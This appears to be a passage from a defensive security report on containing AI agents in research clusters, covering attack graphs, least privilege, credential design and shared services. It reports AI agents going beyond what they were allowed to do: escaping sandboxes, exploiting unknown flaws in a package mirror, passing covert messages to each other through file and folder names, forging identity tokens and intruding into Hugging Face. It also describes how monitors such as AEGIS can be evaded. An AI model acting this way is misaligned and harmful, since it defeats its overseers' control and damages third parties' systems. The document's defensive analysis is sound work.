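Security researchers have drawn graphs like these since the 1990s. In 1998 Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed generating one from a database of known attacks, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's abilities. Each node was a stage of an attack, such as having user rights on a certain machine, and each edge was an action with a probability of success or a cost. Standard shortest-path methods could then find the easiest attacks, and a defender could change the configuration and recompute to see the effect. Phillips and Swiler stated that finding the most likely paths this way required assuming that steps succeed independently.

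Attack graphs in which each node represents the whole state of an attack soon became too large, because the number of nodes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) cites a test of an earlier method on a network of five hosts with eight kinds of attack. The test took two hours and produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The paper's own representation needed at most 229 nodes for the same problem.

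The analysis is simpler if we assume that attackers never have to give up anything they have gained to take another step. The analyst then only needs to record whether the attacker can get each thing and can ignore the order of events, so the work grows polynomially rather than exponentially. The round-by-round search for the reachable set relies on the same assumption.

The assumption ignores defenders' responses, as Ammann and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's agents lost some access after the repairs of 5 July, but only for three days. A map that ignored the repairs would therefore have described the agents' reach on 8 July more accurately than one that assumed the repairs had worked.

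### Heat-ray and accumulated credentials

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), the most relevant study for shared credentials, examines identity snowball attacks on an office network. When someone logs in to a computer, the computer usually receives a credential for acting on that person's behalf. An intruder who controls the computer can use this credential on every other machine where the person has administrator rights, then repeat the process with the credentials of other people logged in to those machines. The intruder needs no software flaw beyond the one that gave access to the first machine.

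The data covered eight and a half days at one large organization in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes (machines, accounts and groups of accounts) and 4,516,176 edges. The edges recorded which accounts had logged in to which machines, which accounts belonged to which groups, and which accounts and groups had administrator rights on which machines. An account that had logged in to a machine even once counted as always available there, on the assumption that people return to the same machines.

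Next they sampled 1,000 machines and worked out how far an intruder could get from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could take over more than 1,000 others. The assumption about repeated logins had little effect on this result. In a separate test on 100 machines, they assumed that each credential vanished immediately after login, and an intruder at the median starting point still reached more than 700 machines within a day.

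Heat-ray is a program for reducing these numbers. It looks for a small set of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces, so it favours edges that lie on many short routes between machines. Some of those edges are rights people need for their work, so an administrator accepts or rejects each proposed removal, and the program uses the answers to estimate which other edges the organization could do without.

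After ten rounds, the number of dangerous starting points in the sample had fallen 96%, from 981 to 41. The program had made 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were workable, and the exercise took under three hours. Over half of the improvement came in the first round, when the number fell to 453. Dunagan and colleagues attribute this drop to removing administrator rights from very large groups, and their breakdown lists only nine such changes in that round. On some machines, groups with thousands of members had held those rights.

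The Heat-ray paper also compares its method with rules of thumb that look at one account or group at a time. Removing administrator rights from groups with many members and rights on many machines left more than 503 dangerous starting points. Limiting powerful accounts to a single machine left more than 776, and doing both left more than 240. This is good evidence for analysing the whole graph, because an edge that looks harmless locally may connect two large parts of a network.

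The 96% comes from a calculation on a graph, and nobody tested it by attacking the network before and after the changes. A machine from which an intruder could reach 1,000 others no longer counted as dangerous, although most organizations would consider that a disaster. The researchers wrote their own guidelines for which changes were workable, after talking to the organization's administrators. A research cluster has fewer people and more short-lived programs than an office network, so the percentages will not apply there. The lopsided pattern may well apply, since one shared credential or mirror can connect every workload in a cluster, much as those large groups connected machines.

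BloodHound, a tool from SpecterOps, now performs this kind of analysis at scale on Windows networks, according to *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025). A graph also helps once an intruder is inside. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) argues that defenders can hardly decide which machine to isolate without knowing how the accounts and machines around it connect. The standard dataset for research on this problem, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has about 1.65 billion events from 58 days, too many for staff to trace these connections by hand during an incident.

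### Flaws that are missing from the map

A graph built from permissions contains only known routes, so it omits any that depend on an unknown software flaw. A graph of OpenAI's cluster drawn on 25 June could have included the shared credential, the mirror and the mirror's internet connection. It would not have had an edge from that credential to administrator rights over the mirror, because the flaw that agents used the next day was unknown.

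One remedy is to assume that an intruder can take over any service within reach, as in the last column of the table. The 2025 ransomware study does something similar, ignoring individual flaws and treating a reachable remote-login service as a likely way in whenever the intruder also has access to an account. This approach is safe but crude, because in a densely connected cluster almost everything will be in reach of everything else, and the map will no longer help anyone decide what to repair first.

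*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2014) instead proposes a measure, k, which is the smallest number of different unknown flaws an intruder would need to reach a given asset. A flaw that works on two machines counts once, because the intruder only has to find it once.

In the invented cluster, k is zero at first for both the internet and the other workloads, since an intruder can reach them with ordinary permissions. A read-only credential raises k to one for the other workloads, and the gateway then raises it to one for the internet. The signature check raises k to two for the other workloads, because an intruder then needs one flaw in the mirror and another in the program that checks signatures. If both programs use the same faulty software library, k may drop back to one. This is another example of the shared cause from the arithmetic of layers, and it is easy to miss in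 a diagram that shows the two programs as separate boxes.

Calculating k exactly is generally impractical for large networks, but Wang and colleagues show that it is feasible to check whether k reaches a small fixed threshold, such as two. The method also assumes a complete attack graph. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, lists this assumption among the method's weaknesses.

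A high k is reassuring only if unknown flaws are hard to find. Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker is much less likely to have two usable flaws than one. OpenAI's agents used one unknown flaw in the mirror on 26 June and a separate one on 8 July. Requiring two unknown flaws is still better than requiring one, but it offers less protection against such an intruder than it did in 2014.

Even the known edges are difficult to record correctly. Dunagan and colleagues relied on periodic scans for administrator rights, which could miss recent changes, and a research cluster changes faster than an office network. A compromised machine may also misreport its own permissions. The researchers took login records from the central server that issues credentials, so an intruder on an ordinary machine could not alter them. They also warned that the finished map needs protection because it lists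 every known route through the network. A laboratory that keeps such a map on its research cluster should make sure no workload can reach it.

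## Least privilege and the removal of standing access

Most access paths in a research cluster exist because someone granted a permission, so a laboratory can close a path by revoking the permission behind it. The rule for deciding which permissions to keep comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They meant the rule mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors, but it also limits damage from attacks.

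The difficulty is defining the job. Defining a researcher's job as "AI research" justifies access to nearly the whole cluster, while defining it as "score these 300 answers" justifies only reading one folder and writing to another.

### What a credential can limit

A credential can limit which actions are allowed, on which objects, for how long, and by whom. Suppose an evaluation run has to read 300 test questions and save its transcripts. An overly broad credential would let anyone who has it read, change or delete everything in the laboratory's storage indefinitely. A least-privilege credential would work only for requests from that run, expire when the run ends, and allow only reading from the questions folder and adding files to the transcripts folder.

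A credential that is narrow in three of these respects can still allow great harm if it is broad in the fourth. If a read-only key that lasts an hour and works for a single workload opens the folder of unreleased weights, an intruder with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could use it to copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. OpenAI's shared mirror credential was too broad in a different respect, because too many workloads held it.

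Administrators usually limit what people and programs can do by assigning them roles, which are named lists of permitted actions on named objects. Kubernetes, for example, checks each request against the roles of the account that sent it and refuses anything they do not allow. Keeping these lists short is harder than checking them, because users complain when a job fails for lack of a right but not when it has too many. A laboratory can log which rights each account uses over a month or so and withdraw the rest, except those needed rarely but urgently, such as the rights to restore a damaged cluster.

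Some rights also allow more than their names suggest. For example, the right to start a container can amount to control of the host if the cluster lets the new container access its host's files.

### One identity for each workload

If 1,000 workloads share one account, that account's role must include every permission any of them needs, and the logs cannot show which workload took which action. Workload identity solves this by giving each workload its own credential, usually without a stored password.

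Tailscale (2026), which makes private-network software that Hugging Face uses, describes how to remove standing access from machines that run automated software tests. The cloud platform has a record of the machines and containers it has started, so it can give a test job a signed token that identifies the job. The job sends this token to the service it needs, which checks the signature and grants the rights an administrator has assigned to that job. An intruder finds no long-lived key to steal, and with careful configuration the token does not work outside the test system.

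This arrangement moves trust to whatever verifies the workload's identity. An intruder who controls a host may be able to impersonate every workload on it, and one who can request other workloads' tokens from the control plane does not need to steal them. The right to request an identity therefore needs to be controlled as carefully as the permissions attached to that identity.

Tokens of this kind usually expire within minutes or hours, and a running workload gets new ones automatically. Expiry is most useful against credentials that leak and stay exposed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also used credentials that third parties had left publicly exposed. A token that somebody left in a public file last year is harmless if it expired an hour later. But expiry does not remove an intruder who is still inside the workload, because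 the intruder gets each new token too.

### Access on request

People need powerful rights only occasionally, so a laboratory can grant them on request. An engineer who needs the stored weights requests access, stating why and for how long. Once a colleague or an automatic rule approves the request, the system assigns the role, then removes it when the time is up. OpenAI's AccessManager worked this way in 2024, with several approvers for access to weights. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended something similar, which they called "separation of privilege", because no single accident or breach of trust can open a lock that needs two keys.

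Replacing permanent access with temporary grants can greatly reduce exposure. If 50 accounts have permanent access to the weights, that is 50 × 24 = 1,200 account-hours of access a day. If the laboratory replaces this with ten one-hour grants a day, the total falls to 10 account-hours, less than 1% as many. An intruder who takes over one of the 50 accounts at a random moment then has about a 0.8% chance (10 in 1,200) of reaching the weights, rather than certain access.

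An intruder who stays in an account longer is more likely to be there when access is granted. If the ten grants go to ten different accounts, an intruder who spends a full day in one of the 50 has a 20% chance of being there for a grant. Over five days, the chance rises to about 67% if the people who need access each day are chosen at random. The 120-fold reduction in account-hours is therefore a fair measure of protection against a brief intrusion, but it greatly overstates protection against a long one. The intruder may also request access in the account holder's name. In that case, a second approver helps only if they check with the account holder another way, such as by phone.

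Human approval does not scale to workloads. If 1,000 runs a day each needed three grants, a single approver working eight hours would have to judge a request about every ten seconds. It is better for the control plane to determine each run's rights from its job description, grant them at launch and revoke them at the end, while people review only the rules and the exceptions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April the company's security team began a company-wide effort that, among other things, cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. Anthropic was worried that well-resourced attackers would want its newest model, Mythos, and that its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls. It did not publish the number of accounts before or after,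 so outsiders cannot calculate the change in account-hours. Including automated accounts was sensible, since a program that keeps its access overnight leaves that access exposed while nobody is using the program.

Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those that other organizations run. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models reached those systems from a third party's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Having fewer privileged accounts inside Anthropic would not have prevented these incidents.

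### Secrets kept outside the workload

A workload cannot leak a credential it never has. Tailscale describes a credential-injecting proxy, a program on a separate, hardened system that receives a request from the workload, adds the necessary credential and forwards it. An intruder in the workload can still send requests through the proxy, but cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere. The proxy can also log each request.

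Alternatively, a vault can store the long-lived credential without ever releasing it, and use it to create short-lived credentials for workloads. Tailscale says such vaults are a lot of work to set up and maintain, and thinks this is why people don't use them. Tailscale sells a proxy, so it has an interest in this comparison, but it also admits that most of its customers have not yet looked at the proxy.

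Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to apply least privilege to their test environments. By default, the environment should be able to connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface should stay outside the environment. Anthropic also asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Keeping the keys outside protects them even if the model takes over the entire environment, but whoever runs the test must then protect the place where the keys are stored.

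### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face lacked several of these limits when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the intrusion to one worker, a dataset-processing program that ran code from a malicious dataset. The intruder then gained control of the machine running the worker, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

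Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that includes the agents' time on other companies' systems before they got into Hugging Face's. The newsletter tl;dr sec, citing the same reconstruction, reports that the intruder had administrator rights on several clusters less than 13 hours after getting in.

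Most of that climb needed no new software flaw. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* summarizes it in twelve steps. In ten of them the intruder read something, mostly credentials, and in the other two it made new tokens using something it had already read. Delinea sells access management, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, from an independent blog, also finds that nearly every step after the first foothold used a credential the systems were built to accept or a right somebody had already granted.

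| What the intruder could use | Limit that was missing | Narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The host machine's own cloud identity | Holder: a worker that handled strangers' files could obtain it | No route from workers to the service that supplies this identity |
| A storage program's right to start containers throughout the cluster, through tokens valid for 24 hours | Actions, objects and time | A smaller role, shorter tokens, and a rule against containers that can control their host |
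| One stored secret with 136 keys | Objects: permission to read one key gave access to all | A separate secret for each service |
| A reusable key for joining the private network | Holder and time | Workload identity for each test machine |
| A connector credential with full rights, shared between clusters | Actions, objects and holder | One credential per cluster, with a narrow role |
| The key that signs identity tokens | Holder: an ordinary cluster secret contained it | A signing service that never releases the key |

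The secret with 136 keys did the most to widen the intrusion. Tailscale and trackr.live both take that number from Hugging Face's reconstruction, so neither independently confirms it. On a map of the cluster, permission to read this secret would be one edge leading to up to 136 more. As trackr.live points out, encrypting the stored secret would not have helped, because the control plane decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it.

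One of the 136 keys let new test machines join Hugging Face's private network. The intruder copied it to outside sandboxes and over several days enrolled 181 machines, each with the full access of a test machine. Another key was the credential for an internal connector, and several clusters gave it full administrator rights. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, as trackr.live relays it, the agent held administrator rights on two clusters "within one second".

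One check did hold when the intruder targeted the system that builds Hugging Face's software. The intruder had obtained a credential that could change code in a few internal repositories and used it to propose a change. According to trackr.live, an execution policy blocked malicious changes to the build scripts, and nothing harmful shipped. The credential was too broad, but the build system did not rely on it alone.

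The harm to customers was small for an intrusion this deep. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The agents' interest in test solutions probably limited the harm more than Hugging Face's controls did, since an intruder with administrator rights on several clusters could have looked for much more.

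### Hugging Face's repairs

Hugging Face closed the routes that let datasets run code, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change addressed a failure in which, according to trackr.live, the company's monitoring connected the suspicious events but did not raise their severity or alert the on-call team.

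Replacing every key the intruder might have read is safer than deciding key by key. If responders have a 1% chance of overlooking any given key and 136 keys to replace, they have about a 75% chance of overlooking at least one, and a single working key may be enough for the intruder to come back.

Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had split the connector credential or narrowed the storage program's role, although its mention of "additional guardrails" could cover both. These changes would matter more in a second attack than new passwords, because a new credential with the same rights would give the next intruder the same access. The company does list "overly broad access, and long-lived credentials" among the weaknesses, in a passage that skybrian copied to a discussion forum in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company's priorities for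 defenders include narrow trust boundaries, short-lived credentials and blocked access to machines' cloud identities.

### An intruder faster than expiry

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedy for an AI intruder is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. This seems right for least privilege, which works equally well against fast and slow intruders, but short-lived credentials lose much of their value against a fast one.

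Suppose tokens last an hour, and an intruder steals one at a random point during that hour. A person who needs half an hour to notice the token and work out what it gives access to will find it expired half the time. An agent that needs one second will be too late once in 3,600 attempts. To stop the agent half the time, the laboratory would have to issue tokens that last two seconds.

At Hugging Face, the storage program's tokens lasted 24 hours, longer than the intruder took to gain administrator rights. One-hour tokens would have made little difference, since the intruder could request new ones while it controlled the machine.

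Expiring credentials could still have interrupted the intruder's slower steps. The network key kept admitting machines for days. A single-use key would have admitted one machine at most, and Tailscale recommends such keys where workload identity is unavailable. Short lifetimes help in cases like this, but they cannot be the main defence against privilege escalation that takes only hours.

Expiry gives no protection once an intruder has the token-signing key, because the intruder can forge tokens with any name and expiry date. The Hugging Face intruder did this, and the system that normally issues tokens had no record of the forged ones. A service can still refuse a forged token on other grounds, such as its own list of permissions, but according to trackr.live, the forged tokens worked on the services the intruder tried.

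Some tokens are valid only at one named service, so a thief cannot use a stolen storage token to send commands to the control plane. This limit is easy to add and useful against stolen tokens, but it does not restrain someone with the signing key, who can sign a new token for a different service.

### Narrower scope, guarded keys and revocation

Limiting how long credentials last offers little protection against a fast intruder, so a laboratory has to limit what each credential permits. If each of Hugging Face's clusters had accepted only its own connector credential, stealing one would have given the intruder access to only one cluster. If the connector had also been given a narrow role, the intruder would not have had administrator rights even there.

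Splitting up secrets works in the same way. An intruder who can read only one service's secret gets only that service's keys. But a cluster administrator can usually read every secret in the cluster, so the most powerful credentials belong outside it, where its administrators have no automatic access to them.

A signing key needs stronger protection than other secrets. A laboratory can keep it in a hardware device or a cloud service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. The article on trackr.live calls this necessary but insufficient, because an intruder who takes over a program that may have anything signed can get forged tokens signed without ever seeing the key. It proposes putting a small signing service in front of the key to check whom each token names, which service it is for and how long it lasts, and to limit how many tokens are signed. An intruder who takes over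 the requesting program can then obtain only the tokens that the program could properly request, and can no longer obtain even those once removed from the cluster. This arrangement adds some delay, and no workload can get a token while the key service is down.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, takes longer than it may seem. Services that check tokens usually keep their own copy of the list of valid signing keys. If a service refreshes its copy every six hours, a token forged with a stolen key can keep working there for up to six hours after the laboratory removes that key from the list, even if the laboratory is already using a replacement. A service that checks every token with the issuer can refuse a bad one much sooner, but it depends on the issuer being available. A laboratory should find out its longest revocation delay before an incident occurs, and trackr.live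 suspects that most organizations have never written theirs down.

Revoking credentials will seldom prevent the first damage from an agent that acts in seconds, but it can end an intrusion and stop a later one from using the same credentials. Defenders can do this without knowing who the intruder is. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it had already revoked the affected credentials, although it did not know which model had attacked it.

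### An agent that misuses rights it needs

Narrow rights do not stop an agent from doing harm with the rights its task requires. The agent may do so on its own, or an outsider may hijack it by hiding instructions in the data it reads. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines hijacked agents on the shared computing clusters that scientists use. Such an agent runs with the full rights of the scientist who started it. It can send data to the outside company that hosts its language model over an encrypted connection the site has already approved, and every identity and permission check succeeds.

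Part of this problem is ordinary excess privilege. A scientist who works on three projects can read the files of all three, and so can her agent, even if its task concerns only one. Li and colleagues built AEGIS, which in effect gives the agent a second, narrower set of permissions based on its task, then monitors whether the agent stays within them.

Before the job starts, AEGIS creates a profile that sets which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how long it may run, and how much data it may read or send. The scientist can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

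While the job runs, a monitor in the machine's operating system records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts, where it connects and how much data it moves. Every second it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, because the agents may be trying to pass data between them. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

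The comparison between agents is particularly relevant to what happened in July. A verifier monitoring OpenAI's mirror for that pattern might have exposed the message board early, although AEGIS itself monitors files and network connections on the cluster's machines.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a machine with 256 processor cores. In three, the agent wrongly trusted instructions from a shared project folder, a temporary folder shared with other users' jobs, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time, though the monitor slowed some file operations by up to 28% in a worst-case test consisting only of file operations.

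The half-second detection time mostly reflects the design of the test, because the attacks began midway between two summaries. It also excludes the time needed to stop the job. With a summary every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. 519 bytes is a trivial part of a scientific dataset, but a signing key can be as short as 32 bytes. An agent that can read such a key can leak it before AEGIS reacts, so this kind of monitoring does not replace keeping secrets out of the agent's reach.

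On recorded traces of the same four attacks, three more conventional defences (a network filter against data leaks, an audit of file access, and a strict sandbox) each detected two. Analysis of each agent's behaviour in isolation detected none. These results support combining several kinds of evidence.

The perfect score deserves less weight because Li and colleagues chose both the attacks and the checks. When they switched off any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed only the attack that matched it. This shows that the checks work, but it is little evidence of how often AEGIS would catch an attack that nobody had planned for. In that comparison, detecting the compromised tool depended on a list of known malicious instructions, an optional feature that is off by default and that new wording could evade.

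The test for false alarms was also small. AEGIS raised none during six legitimate workflows totaling 42 actions, but a system that wrongly flags 1% of actions would still have about a 66% chance of raising none in a test that size. In a cluster where agents take 100,000 actions a day, that error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms daily, some of which would slow or stop people's work.

AEGIS also assumes that the intruder does not control the operating system of the machine it runs on. OpenAI's agents violated that assumption twice in July, when they took over virtual machines around their sandboxes and later a whole worker node. A laboratory would have to place the monitor outside anything the agent might take over, such as on the host beneath a virtual machine, but this would still fail if the agent gained control of the host.

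Unlike the scientific sites in the study, an AI laboratory runs its models on its own servers, so the connection between an agent and its model need not leave the laboratory. For most internal work, the laboratory can therefore close the most awkward leak in the study, which was through an approved connection to an outside company.

The profile remains the weak point, because AEGIS treats anything the profile permits as acceptable. Li and colleagues recommend that people review profiles when the stakes are high. This is practical for an evaluation with a thousand near-identical runs, which can share one profile. It is much harder for an agent that helps a researcher with varied tasks throughout the day, because a profile loose enough to avoid repeatedly interrupting the work would permit most of what an intruder might want.

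## Removing, splitting or replacing shared services

Narrow permissions do little good if a service that an agent may use will take a forbidden action for it. Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper set out least privilege, also proposed the principle of least common mechanism, under which designers minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives two reasons to minimize mechanisms shared between users. A shared mechanism can carry information from one user to another, especially if it stores data that several users can change. It must also be safe enough for its most demanding user, which is harder than satisfying one or two people. The paper recommends giving each user a private copy of a routine rather than putting it in the core of the operating system, because a user who distrusts the private copy can replace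 it or do without it.

In a research cluster, the package mirror corresponds to the shared routine, and packages installed in each container before launch correspond to the private copies. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May is the kind of information path Saltzer and Schroeder warned about 51 years earlier. The mirror served both ordinary training exercises, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and tests of hacking ability, so it needed to be secure enough for the hacking tests.

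### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a different danger in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that folder, and the billing records were lost.

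The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was working with both its own rights and its caller's, and it had no way to specify which it was using for each file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for a caller that lacks it.

A package mirror can become a confused deputy in the same way. OpenAI let its models install packages through a mirror that had internet access the models lacked. If a workload can influence which address the mirror contacts, the firewall allows the request because it comes from the mirror. Making the workload's credential read-only does not prevent this, because the request is itself a read.

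Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. To make the compiler overwrite the billing file, a customer would have had to give it a capability for that file, and no customer had one. Capabilities only partly suit a mirror, because a mirror exists to fetch things its callers cannot. The laboratory therefore has to decide beforehand which fetches are legitimate, so that callers can choose a package from a list but cannot supply an address.

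### Four properties of a dangerous service

A shared service is most dangerous when untrusted workloads can call it and write to it, when it has more access than they do, and when it serves many of them. An intruder can attack any service it can call, and if it can also write to the service, it can leave messages or altered files there. An intruder that tricks or takes over the service gains its extra access. If the service has many users, the damage can spread to all of them.

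| Service | Can untrusted workloads call it? | Can they write to it? | Does it have more access than they do? | Does it serve many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Yes | They should not, but could at OpenAI | Yes, if it fetches from the internet | Yes |
| Web cache | Yes | Indirectly, by choosing which pages it stores | Yes, if it fetches live pages | Yes |
| Image registry | Seldom necessary, because hosts fetch the images | Only the build system needs to | Yes, because hosts run what it supplies | Yes |
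| Secrets store | Avoidable | No | Yes, it holds other programs' credentials | Yes |
| Log collector | Yes | Yes, by design | It needs very little | Yes |
| Scheduler | Avoidable | Only if they can submit jobs | Yes, it can start jobs on any host | Yes |

The package mirror and the web cache pose the greatest risk, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through both on 26 May. An image registry should pose less risk, but OpenAI's mirror handled container images as well as packages, so a workload that could install packages could also access the images. Separate servers would probably have closed that route without affecting the workloads, which did not need to call an image registry.

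Workloads do not need to call the secrets store if the control plane fetches their secrets at launch, or if a proxy adds credentials to their requests. The store is still valuable to an intruder who takes over a program that is allowed to call it, so only a few programs should be allowed to, and each should be able to read only its own secrets.

A log collector has to accept entries from every workload, including hostile ones. Workloads can use it to pass messages to each other only if they can read each other's entries, which they have no need to do. The people and monitoring programs that read the logs are more exposed, because an intruder can put any text in an entry. They therefore have to treat entries as untrusted.

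Most evaluations never contact the scheduler, so it poses no risk in them. But if a laboratory wants its agents to run their own experiments, the agents must be able to submit jobs. The scheduler could then become a confused deputy by launching a job with looser network rules than the agent that submitted it. The control plane can prevent this by never giving a job more rights than its submitter has.

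### Five ways to change a service

Removing a shared service eliminates all four properties because there is no longer a service to call, but the need it met remains. A laboratory that removes its package mirror can build packages into the container before launch, but someone has to predict what each run will need. If the prediction covers 99% of the packages that agents try to install, and each run tries to install 20, about 18% of runs will lack at least one.

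Missing packages can also be a security problem. OpenAI found that its models increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings during training, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. Both of the May episodes that led to the message board began with a file that an agent could not get. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the board. A laboratory that removes a service should therefore check that agents can still complete their tasks without it. Otherwise, the removal may create more of the situations in which agents start looking for a way out of their environment.

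The next strongest option is to give each workload its own copy of the service. Workloads cannot see files written to each other's private mirrors, so they cannot use those files to exchange messages, and an intruder who takes over one mirror controls a program that no other workload uses. The workloads may still share hardware, which is also a mechanism common to them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's red-team agents communicated through a processor's cache.

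Some agents are supposed to work together. For a fraction of its training samples, OpenAI lets a model delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through a dedicated tool. A channel that connects a fixed group of agents for one task allows this without a general file store that agents outside the group can read.

A private copy with its own live internet connection is a poor defence against escape, because it gives each workload a private route out. A shared mirror with no internet connection protects the internet better. The five options are therefore only roughly in order of strength, and the best choice depends on whether a laboratory is more worried about spread between workloads or about escape.

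A read-only snapshot is a fixed collection of files on a server that accepts no changes from its callers and has no internet access. Staff choose the packages, a separate machine downloads them, and a transfer process copies them into the cluster. No workload can contact the download machine. This design closes the route to the internet and prevents workloads with ordinary permissions from altering the collection.

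A snapshot server can also be a much simpler program than a full mirror. Between 26 June and 13 July, OpenAI's agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the mirror. One was in how it renewed credentials, another in how it stored external images, and a third in how it processed package contents. A server that only hands out fixed files does none of these things, so it has less code in which an intruder could find a flaw. It will still have some flaws, and an intruder who finds one may be able to change what every other workload installs.

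Snapshots go out of date, and laboratories will be tempted to automate the updates. If agents could add any package to a list that a machine downloads every night, the list would work like the old mirror, only more slowly. Each request would send text chosen by an agent to an outside site, and each delivery would bring back a file from a place the agent had picked. Having staff approve additions avoids this but delays them.

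If the laboratory has to keep the full service, it can put a narrow interface in front, such as a small gateway that accepts requests for a specific version of a package and refuses everything else, including uploads, searches and administration. An intruder can then reach only the parts of the service that handle those requests. The service still has its internet connection and any flaws that a permitted request can trigger, and the gateway may have flaws of its own.

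An interface can also easily allow more than intended. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI restricted the types of request that agents could make to the mirror. The agents had been leaving messages in files, and two days later they were putting them in folder names, which was possible because the mirror still let callers choose names that other callers could see. To close such a channel, the gateway has to accept only names already on the laboratory's list.

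Patching, the weakest option, removes known flaws but leaves all four properties unchanged. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI on his weblog, pointed to the release notes for one version of the mirror's software, which credit OpenAI with finding eight separately catalogued flaws. These findings help everyone who runs the software, but they also suggest how many flaws a large program can contain even after years of use by security-conscious companies. A laboratory should patch whatever it keeps, including its gateways and snapshot servers, but should not assume that all the flaws have been found.

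### False images and signatures

On 9 July an agent got the mirror to store an image from an outside account under a trusted name. According to OpenAI, the agent was trying to complete its task by taking control of the container that served as its test target, not the whole cluster. To do this, it needed the container to start from the false image. If the evaluation system had created or restarted the container, the agent's code could have run automatically.

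The attack depended on the difference between an image's name and its contents. An image usually has a tag, a readable name that anyone with write access to the repository can point to a different image. In a separate episode that month, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used exposed credentials to add a tag to someone else's repository on an outside platform. An image also has a digest, a long number calculated from its contents. Changing a single byte changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make different contents with the same digest.

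The program that builds images signs a statement containing each image's name and digest, using a key that the registry never has. Before a host starts a container, it calculates the digest of the image it received and checks it against the signed statement. If the digests differ or the signature is invalid, the host refuses to start the container. An intruder with full control of the registry can then withhold an image but cannot replace it. This check would have stopped the false image of 9 July whether or not anyone knew about the flaw in the mirror.

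The signature has to cover the name as well as the contents. Otherwise an intruder could answer a request for one trusted image with a different trusted image, perhaps one with a weakness. The intruder could also supply an old version of the right image, which has a valid signature but contains a flaw that the laboratory has since repaired. Evaluations can easily prevent this because their test targets rarely change. The job description can list the exact digest of every image, and the host can reject anything else.

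Signing moves trust from the registry to the builder and the host. An intruder who takes over the build system can have a harmful image signed, and one who controls a host can switch off the check. A valid signature shows where an image came from, not that it is safe to run. Signatures also do nothing about message boards or internet access, so the other changes to a registry are still needed.

### Patching against removal at OpenAI

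OpenAI tried both approaches on its package mirror within a month. On 6 July it rebuilt the mirror, withdrawing the shared credential from new workloads, blocking the paths the agents had exploited and limiting the types of request the mirror would accept. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, and after 20 July OpenAI removed the mirror from its research container service. By mid-August it had also removed other potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

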